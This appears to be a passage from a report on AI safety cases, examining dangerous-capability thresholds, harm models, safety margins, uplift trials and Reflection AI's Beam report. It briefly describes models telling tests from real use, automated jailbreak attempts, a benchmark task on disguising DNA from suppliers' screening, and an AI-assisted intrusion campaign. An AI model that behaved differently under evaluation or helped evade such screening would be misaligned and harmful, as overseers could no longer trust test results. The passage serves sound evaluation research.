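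| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

An inability argument can fail before anyone has demonstrated the ability, as happened with OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model and slowed its work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 1 September the company had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. The inability argument had already failed in August, because the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold.

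Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, was too low as written until May 2026. A model crossed it by significantly helping a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that "many models already" met this threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic said the literal reading didn't match the risk it was worried about, and rewrote the threshold. A model now crosses it only if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

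The new wording may well be better, since a model that summarises papers for an expert arguably gives "significant help" without making a catastrophe much more likely. But a company that raises a threshold after conceding that its models cross the old one should publish the risk model behind the change. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed a flawed threshold or raised it for convenience.

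Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that it didn't yet know where the cybersecurity threshold should be, then dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to it.

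Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models now block most cyber work, and vetted security professionals can apply for three tiers of fuller access. A company can therefore apply safeguards without setting a threshold, but outsiders then don't know which test result would have led it to omit them.

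### Abilities and added harm

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the added harm that would result. Abilities are easier to test for, but the developer then has to argue separately that models without them are safe enough. A threshold for added harm already includes that judgement, but testing the model can't settle whether it has crossed the threshold, because that also depends on how many people misuse the model, what they attack and what they could have done without it. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's.

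A threshold based on what a model adds also needs a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raised attackers' success by 20% over the one before, none would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they would raise it sixfold.

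### From a threshold to a cut-off score

The developer has to turn "the level of a cybersecurity apprentice" into a score before anyone can test M against it. Goemans and colleagues think the ideal way to do this is to have real non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only web search.

Suppose 20 apprentices solve an average of 9 of M's 30 challenges and 20 non-experts solve an average of 2. If the apprentices' scores have a standard deviation of 3, the 95% confidence interval for their true average runs from 7.6 to 10.4, so a careful developer would set the cut-off at 7.6 or lower. There is good reason to set it lower, because about one apprentice in ten would solve 5 or fewer, and an analyst who solves 5 with M's help can already do what some working apprentices do.

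Low motivation is less of a problem here than in uplift trials, because if the apprentices don't try hard, the cut-off will be too low, which errs on the side of safety.

When experiments are too slow or dangerous, developers can ask experts to estimate how each group would score. In a Delphi study, experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. This reduces disagreement, but the experts can still be wrong. Forecasters expected about five times as many novices with AI to finish Active Site's core laboratory tasks as actually did.

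Anthropic no longer fixes cut-offs in advance. It says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers for a strong argument instead. This avoids committing a company to a test that later turns out to be bad, but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

### Attempts, chance of success and harm

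Human baselines show which scores go with which skill level, but not how much harm people at that level would do. For that, Anterola and colleagues use a risk model. For each route to harm, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The harm added by AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all routes.

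They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten routes. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they assume that there are 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed. That adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

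The ten routes together add $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public. This total counts only extra attempts, so it could be too low. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

To allow for other ways of releasing the model, they multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access:

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
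|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under a California law. To bring the totals below that, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Vetting does this in the table only because they assumed factors that small. Checking those factors would require data on how often impostors pass the vetting, users get round refusals and accounts are stolen. A developer that relies on vetting to stay below $1 billion is no longer arguing inability, because its case depends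 on a safeguard.

Under their proposed common minimum threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, a model would cross the lowest level once it could complete The Last Ones at all with 100 million tokens. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate would have to be above zero. But any success puts the lower end above zero, and even one completion in ten runs gives 0.25%. A single success would therefore be enough to cross the threshold, which is reasonable for a safety threshold but defeats the purpose of the interval.

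A model that fails every run isn't clearly below the threshold either. Anterola and colleagues list success rates under 5% for models that failed all of their 10 or 15 runs, but 10 failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, and 15 rule out only rates above about 18%.

The range also misses most of the harm they estimate. If an AI model never completed the range, the estimate would fall only from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. The lower figure still includes the phishing figures assumed for Mythos Preview, so it isn't an estimate for a weak model. Even so, failing the range is not enough to show that a model adds little harm.

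For attacks on large organisations, Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on the cyber range as its real-world success rate. Multiplying separate estimates for each phase of such an attack gives 8.4%, which would cut the estimated harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Their cyber estimate is usable as a rough order of magnitude, mainly because breach reports, insurance claims and better tests could correct each of its inputs.

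### Why the biological evidence is too thin

Biology has no such record because successful sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times. The number of attempts is close to zero, there is no observed success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but no data could show that their estimates are wrong.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory problem-solving, and no widely accepted AI test covers preparing the agent for use or releasing it. Anthropic's trials, in which people write plans with and without AI, come closest to testing the whole chain. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as plans written without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. Experts then judged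 Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, these differences could be noise.

The proposal therefore only describes what a biological threshold would look like. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates thousands of times to allow for uncertainty. The model would cross the threshold if the 90th-percentile estimate of the gain in overall success was above, say, twofold. The gain would also have to come mainly from obtaining materials, preparing the agent and releasing it, because Anterola and colleagues argue that more help with planning matters little while those stages remain hard.

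That last argument is true of the absolute chance of success but not of the relative increase. Suppose planning succeeds 40% of the time and all the later stages together succeed 0.1% of the time. If AI raises the planning figure to 80%, the overall chance doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%, though it is still tiny. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths per attempt rise from 400 to 800. Help with planning matters little only if attackers could already plan well without it.

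### A harm threshold for M

The same formula can be used to check whether "the level of an apprentice" is the right threshold for M. Suppose 2,000 non-experts a year try to attack water companies and similar targets, each success costs $2 million, and M's release would lead to 10% more attempts. Suppose also that non-experts succeed 0.5% of the time and apprentices 2%. On M's 30 challenges, the baseline was 2 solved for non-experts and 9 for apprentices. If the chance of success rises linearly between those baselines, each extra challenge solved adds about 0.21 percentage points.

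| | Attempts | Chance of success | Yearly harm | Added by M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without M | 2,000 | 0.5% | $20 million | |
| With M, analysts solve 2.5 challenges | 2,200 | 0.6% | $26.4 million | $6.4 million |
| With M, analysts reach apprentice level (9) | 2,200 | 2% | $88 million | $68 million |

If society would accept $10 million of added harm in return for M's benefits, the threshold should be just under 3 challenges. A developer that set the threshold at 9, the apprentices' average, could truthfully report that M was below it even if M added almost seven times the acceptable harm.

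### Whether the numbers are worth having

Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on risk because it would imply too much rigour, and they would be wary of this calculation. The example for M supports their concern, because if the estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success could each be three times too high or too low, the estimate of yearly harm could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

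However, a qualitative judgement depends on the same unknowns. Anyone who calls M's risk acceptable has assumed something about how many people will misuse it and how often they will succeed. Critics can at least see that assumption when it is stated as a number. Goemans and colleagues concede that qualitative thresholds leave a lot of room for interpretation.

A numerical estimate is most convincing when its conclusion holds for every plausible input. Anterola and colleagues say their finding on public access meets this standard, because the added harm stays far above $1 billion whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. But this check varies only the cost of cybercrime. They also assumed how many extra attacks AI would cause, and their central estimate would fall below $1 billion if those assumptions were about 68 times too high. An error that large seems unlikely, but nobody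 has measured the true figure.

Rough numbers can be used to find a threshold that is wrong by a large factor, like the apprentice line for M, but they are a poor basis for concluding that M is safe because $6.4 million is less than $10 million.

### What changes after release

What attackers can do with M will change after release, even if its weights stay the same. They can write better agent software, buy more tokens as prices fall, and train the model further if they get the necessary access. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and programmers' forums for new techniques, but note that some people have reasons to keep their improvements private. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend heavily on prompts,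 tools and the systems around them.

Harm can also grow when M's abilities don't. If M became popular and the number of attempts rose to 4,000, a 0.6% success rate would mean $48 million of harm, or $28 million more than without M. That increase is nearly three times the limit, yet M would be no closer to a threshold defined by ability.

Many agents working together could raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a project in which coordinated AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. This doesn't show how much coordination helped, because a single agent might have found many of them. One person could also launch thousands of attacks using agents that run without supervision, which would break the risk model's assumption that the number of attackers limits the number of attempts.

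Some changes make M less dangerous. For example, defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws. Anterola and colleagues do not count this benefit, but they calculate that even if better defences cancelled all the added harm from phishing, fraud and other common attacks, about $18 billion a year in other added harm would remain.

### How wide the safety margin should be

A safety margin has to cover the improvements that developers expect after the test. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues include a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompts and agent software, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. The supporting evidence would include a forecast based on past trends. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

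Under the harm limit, analysts can solve at most about 0.85 more challenges with M than without it. Suppose past trends suggest that a year of better software would double the help M gives, and that further training would multiply it by another 1.5. The help could then triple, so to stay within the limit, M can add no more than about 0.28 challenges when tested.

Ruling out such a small gain takes many participants. If analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 2, ruling out a gain of 0.85 takes about 70 people per group for a model that provides no help to have an 80% chance of passing. Ruling out a gain of 0.28 takes about 620 per group, because a gain one-third the size requires about nine times as many participants. A developer that can't afford a trial this large could choose a cheaper test, but it shouldn't drop the margin without saying so.

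The margin can also run out early. Suppose the developer retests M after six months with the latest tools and finds that the help has grown by a factor of 2.5. At that rate, it will reach the limit of three in about five more weeks, well before the year ends. The safety case should therefore expire when the measured improvement reaches the limit or at the end of the year, whichever comes first.

Anthropic has had trouble with margins. In its first policy, it promised a "6x scaling buffer", a gap wide enough for a sixfold increase in effective training compute. In October 2024, it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this gap, and that existing techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but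 a margin based on past trends would not cover a sudden jump.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it when the margin runs out. Goemans and colleagues warn that the developer will have strong commercial reasons not to, and that harm could spread before anyone notices. A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw the model, so the original margin has to cover every improvement for as long as the model is useful to an attacker, and a one-year forecast is far too short.

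## Checking test results against the world

M's safety case now has a threshold and a margin, but it still assumes that people who get little help from M on 30 challenges would also get little help from it when attacking a working system. The developer can't check this assumption directly, but it can check how well its tests predict results that people can safely observe.

AI research is a useful field for trying out such checks because researchers can run both the test and the real task. Developers treat the ability to automate this research as potentially dangerous, since it could bring more capable models sooner, but the work itself is mostly harmless programming.

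### Predicting results before seeing them

One method is to predict how a model will do in untested conditions, then run the test and score the prediction. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all predictions, so lower is better. If the model fails, a prediction that gave it a 90% chance of success scores 0.81, and one that gave it 60% scores 0.36. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, recommends scores of this kind because they penalise confident errors. It also recommends checking forecasts after conditions have changed sharply.

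Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied this method to METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's usual calculation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian took the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, fitted statistical models to four-fifths of the data at a time and predicted the rest. The statistical models without METR's assumption predicted better. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A developer whose system had a three-minute horizon might therefore think it was well below a 30-minute horizon, when the margin was actually small.

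The tasks they predicted came from the same collection as the rest, so the result doesn't show that the predictions would hold elsewhere. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) extended CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research, with 19 new tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original didn't cover. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected original tasks and 89.5% of the new ones, so a prediction that it would score about the same on both would have been close. But with only 19 new tasks, the 95% interval for the second score runs from 69% to 97%, and the new tasks involved the same kind of work as the originals.

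A more ambitious approach is to predict an AI system's performance from its underlying abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the analogy of a high jumper: knowing that she can clear two metres predicts her next jump better than knowing that she clears 85% of her attempts. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes training a separate program to predict an AI system's score from features of the system and the task. A reliable figure like the jumper's two metres would greatly help an inability argument, but hacking ability seems too uneven to provide one. Meta's Cybench results suggested this unevenness, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also warns of it.

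Scoring forecasts also works poorly when successes are rare. If M succeeds 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1% gets 0.0099. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a very large number of runs. M's developer should therefore also score forecasts on easier tasks that M sometimes solves, and on stronger models, so that a forecaster can't do well by predicting failure every time.

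### Running cheap and realistic tests on the same models

The developer can also give several models both a quick test and a realistic one, and see whether the quick test's scores predict the realistic test's scores. In software engineering, the usual quick test is whether a model's code passes automated checks. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software reviewed code that had passed and would have rejected about half of it.

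Tests of ordinary work show a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched a paid professional's work on 15.8% of the projects in a benchmark of real freelance work. That rate is low, but it is up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out.

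In these examples, the simpler test made models look more useful than they were, which is the safer error for an inability claim. Such tests can also underestimate models. Dong and colleagues started with runs marked as failures and found 16 in which the agent had done the job. METR's study could not have found errors of this kind because it started with code that had passed.

For an inability claim, the important cases are models that fail M's challenges but can find flaws in real software. A few such models can exist even when results on the two tests are strongly correlated. Suppose 12 models fail both tests. Even if they were a random sample of the models that fail M's challenges, up to 22% of such models could still succeed on real software, at 95% confidence. Twelve models from three companies would provide less evidence, because models from the same company tend to have similar weaknesses.

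Realistic tests with people are harder still to run on many models. Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce 20 papers with or without an AI agent, and the agent cut the time by more than half. The true time saving is probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the work was done. So agents that score almost 100% on CORE-Bench roughly double a person's speed at similar work. The study didn't pair weaker agents with people, so it doesn't show how much an agent that scores 50% would speed them up.

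### Changing one thing at a time

A third method is to repeat a test while changing only the user, the tools or the setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. If the result holds after several changes, there is more reason to expect it to hold after the next.

The method can mislead when the effect of one change depends on another. Nadgir and colleagues ran the same 39 CORE-Bench tasks with different agent software, though the models' reasoning settings also varied a little:

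| Agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51% |
| OpenCode | 82% | 85% |
| The model company's own | 92% | 95% |

CORE-Agent was the best choice for Claude and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who compared the software using only Claude would have picked CORE-Agent, then used it to test GPT-5.4 and underestimated that model by more than 40 points.

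With three kinds of user, three sets of tools and three settings, changing one thing at a time takes seven tests, while trying every combination takes 27. A sensible compromise is to run the seven tests and add the combinations an attacker is most likely to choose.

### METR's trials of software developers

METR's studies of software developers show how quickly a finding about one configuration can go out of date. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI was making them faster. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, except as a warning against relying on participants'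 estimates of their own speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

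Selection like this can hide a large effect. Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 24%, but if developers hold back all 40 of those tasks, the trial finds no saving. A similar trial of M could understate M's effect in the same way if the analysts with the most to gain from M refused to risk being placed in the group without it.

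*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers it unlikely that anyone will repeat the original measurements now that AI tools are so common. METR has since used other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026. The median answers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt a gain that large. METR also points out that time saved can differ from value gained, because people take on different tasks when they have AI. For example, a programmer might use AI to build something in an hour that would otherwise have taken her a week, but that she would never have thought worth building without AI.

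METR then spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

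The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

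METR's pilot study, published on 30 November 2026, compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, so it didn't need a group without AI. METR randomly assigned each person one of the models and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

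METR presents this as a trial of the method. It published the result as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research, and it says such notes don't necessarily reflect the views of the whole organisation. Fixing the task stops participants from holding back tasks they want AI for, but the pilot used only one task, so it can't show whether the speed-up would hold on others. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 worked at 0.8 times their unaided speed, people with Fable 5 would work at 1.44 times theirs. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed, those with Fable 5 would work at 3.6 times their unaided speed.

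### Comparing tests with incidents and use

Before release, the developer has to say what would count against its predictions, so that it can later compare them with what people do with the model. METR (2026), for example, judged it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, based on limited access and before finishing its longer study of Anthropic. That judgement would be easier to check later if METR had attached a probability and named an observable result, such as the model completing a whole research project without human decisions.

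Usage data can seem to contradict a test result when the two measure different things. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, 99.9% of the model's turns ended within about 42 minutes. METR's figure is how long a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is how long the model ran before it stopped or someone interrupted it, so the sevenfold gap doesn't mean that METR overstated the model's ability.

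Real cyberattacks are the closest thing to a direct check on a claim like M's. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Tests in which a model works alone would probably have understated what this group could do, because people chose the targets and guided the attack. Tests that use a scoring program to catch errors might have overstated it, because the model sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and an attacker on a live network has no such program.

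The attack doesn't refute an earlier inability claim, since Anthropic had set no cybersecurity threshold at the time. It also involved skilled attackers, so it is little evidence of what novices could do. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real attacks, but that trend can't show whether a particular test was wrong. To show that, an incident report would have to include the model version, the tools, how often the attackers tried, and what they could do without AI. Companies seldom publish all of this.

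METR has also looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI has made them more frequent. Such records can reveal an overall change that no single incident would, but they can't easily show which model caused it.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence of inability. If M contributed to five successful attacks and investigators had a 10% chance of tracing each one to M, there would be a 59% chance that they traced none. The released version also has safeguards, which may have prevented attacks that M was capable of supporting.

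### When nobody can observe the real harm

All four methods can check predictions about harmless work, and sometimes about minor crimes. They can't directly check predictions about the harm that matters most, because it happens too rarely to measure and would be too dangerous to reproduce in a test. Validation therefore relies on milder outcomes or on single steps, and people disagree about whether that is enough.

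Medicine has the same problem when a trial measures something easier to observe than death. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial, patients taking either of two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

Those who think milder evidence is enough can point out that developers and governments have to decide anyway. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. If a harm requires certain intermediate steps, those steps can also be strong evidence.

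Barnett and Thiergart think that current evidence falls well short. One of their objections is that developers often assume a model will show a milder ability before a dangerous one, so that testing for the milder one gives them time to react. But the two could appear together if the same improvement produces both, or so close together that the dangerous one appears before the next scheduled test. Attackers may also use methods that testers never considered. Models that recognise a test are another problem. A November 2026 note from METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

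Evidence from a milder task seems good enough when a weak model fails a necessary step by a wide margin. More results on the same task don't help much when there is another route, such as phishing, or when one lucky success is enough.

### A validation plan for M

The plan below tests only whether M helps non-experts find software flaws. Phishing needs a separate plan. M's developer preregisters everything below, including the results it expects, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends.

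1. **Predictions.** Testers collect 20 old versions of programs that water companies use, each with a flaw that became public only after M's training data ended. The developer states the probability that M, working alone without safeguards, will find each flaw, and does the same for 11 other models. It adds easier exercises that some of the models should solve.

2. **Paired tests.** All 12 models attempt the original 30 challenges and the 20 programs. If any model fails every challenge but finds a flaw in a program, the challenges are not a reliable proxy. The developer must then stop using M's 300 zeros as evidence about real software.

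3. **A trial with people.** The developer randomly assigns 200 data analysts to work on the programs with or without M. Each has several weeks, $1,000 and a copy of the web saved before the flaws became public. A group of apprentices does the same work without M, to provide a baseline.

4. **Variations.** Smaller groups repeat the trial with people who use AI every day, with the newest public agent software, and on a replica of an industrial network that still has its factory passwords. A last group gets all three changes at once.

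Suppose analysts without M find an average of 2 flaws and apprentices find 8. Under the harm limit worked out earlier, M may close about 12% of the gap between the two groups, which here is 0.73 flaws. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the main trial leads to these decisions, using one-sided 95% limits:

| Extra flaws found with M, on average | Decision |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.26 | The claim survives for now |
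| 0.26 to 1.2 | The trial doesn't support the claim, so the developer adds safeguards |
| More than 1.2 | The trial overturns the claim |

If M gives no help, the trial has about an 82% chance of producing the first result. That result applies only to the tools available during the trial. To allow for M's help tripling over the next year, the developer would have to rule out a gain of 0.24 flaws, which takes about 840 people per group. A developer that can't run a trial that large has to repeat the smaller one as tools improve, and shouldn't publish M's weights based on the smaller trial.

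After release, the number of attacks each year varies too much to show reliably whether the claim is true. The earlier example assumed 10 successful attacks a year without M and a limit of five more. Even without M, chance would produce 15 or more in about one year out of 12. The developer should instead investigate any confirmed case in which a non-expert used M to find a flaw in a working system, and suspend the claim during the investigation. Testers would give the attacker's prompts and tools to a new group of analysts and repeat the main trial on programs that the attacker never saw. If those analysts find over 1.2 more flaws on average than analysts without M, the claim is false, even if M passed every test before release.

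## Published inability claims examined

M is hypothetical, so its developer can plan checks in advance. Readers of a claim about a real model usually see it only after testing is over, and have to work out which of its premises the evidence supports. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a good first case because it gives detailed results and the company has released Beam's weights, so nobody can withdraw the model if the report's inability claim is wrong.

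Reflection AI rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat beyond what comparable open models already pose. The rating is a claim about how much Beam adds to existing models. After a trial with novices, the company also concluded that Beam gives them no material help with biological weapons, which is much closer to a claim of inability.

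### Beam's biology tests

Beam took four sets of biology questions alongside 12 other open models:

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology (text questions) | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

An inability argument needs tests that the model fails, but Beam beat the experts on all four tests. It also ranked highest on the two tests most closely related to weapons, although only one percentage point separated the top five models on the pathogen test.

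Beam also did two of the ABC-Bench agent tasks. In one, it designed working sets of DNA fragments for all ten targets within three attempts each. In the other, disguising DNA from suppliers' safety checks, it averaged 27.9% and ranked 11th. It scored 51.6% and ranked fifth when only the best of its three attempts on each target counted. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can check the results and keep the best one.

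For chemical weapons, the only test of ability was a set of 408 multiple-choice questions, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the other models between 58.6% and 78.2%. For loss of control, Reflection AI mostly tested how Beam behaves, which supports a trustworthiness argument instead of an inability argument.

### Twenty novices with five hours each

The human trial is the main remaining evidence that Beam can't help a novice. Reflection AI recruited 20 people with no scientific or technical education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a strong open model already available. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no help except from their assigned model. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

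The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Given the small sample and the outlier, the company said it could conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial doesn't support that conclusion. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial couldn't measure uplift over other tools. The person who scored 56 might have done as well with a search engine. If they couldn't have, Kimi K3 helped one novice in ten produce a much fuller plan in an afternoon, which would be evidence against the conclusion. That score is an outlier, but the most successful users matter more than the typical user when the concern is catastrophic harm.

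Ten people per group is also too few to show that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. Even if novices were twice as likely to reach a score like 56 with Beam (one in five) as with Kimi K3 (one in ten), there would be an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of ten Beam users reached it.

Beam's zeros may also reflect refusals. On a separate test, it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection AI does not report how many requests Beam refused in the trial or describe any retraining to remove refusals. Because the weights are public, an attacker could do that retraining.

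The company also cites outside testing, but the biology tests measured how well Beam's safeguards worked and don't show what Beam could do without them. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario to get dangerous information out of Beam. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the biology scenarios.

Reflection AI lists limits of the trial, including its sample size, single pathogen and lack of laboratory work, and calls it one piece of evidence among several. Reflection AI could reasonably have reported that the trial found no sign that Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3, but was too small to rule this out.

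### Claims that a model adds little

The claim that Beam adds little to existing open models has better support. On every biology question set, at least one of the other models scored higher than Beam or within about a point of it. Nobody can withdraw those models either, so the baseline will remain.

Comparisons also have an advantage over absolute scores, because faults that affect every model equally partly cancel out. If a grader rejects a fifth of each model's correct answers, all the scores are too low but the ranking may still be right. Faults that affect one model more than the others don't cancel out this way. For example, Nadgir and colleagues found agent software that suited Claude but badly held back GPT-5.4.

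Something similar may have happened in Beam's hacking tests, which used 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most other models solved all or nearly all of them. Yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. Uneven ability could explain this, but so could faulty tools or refusals. Reflection AI used its own general-purpose agent software and says better software could raise the score materially. Beam's true rank is uncertain without the transcripts, which would show why it failed the five easy challenges.

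Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular judged that the model "in its tested form" did not materially change the cyber threat. This qualification is sensible, but the judgment does not cover the other forms in which people who download an open model will use it.

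Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing that many similar models use. If two models each succeed in 1% of attempts but one costs a third as much to run, an attacker who can afford 100 attempts with the more expensive model can afford 300 with the cheaper one. Her chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 95%.

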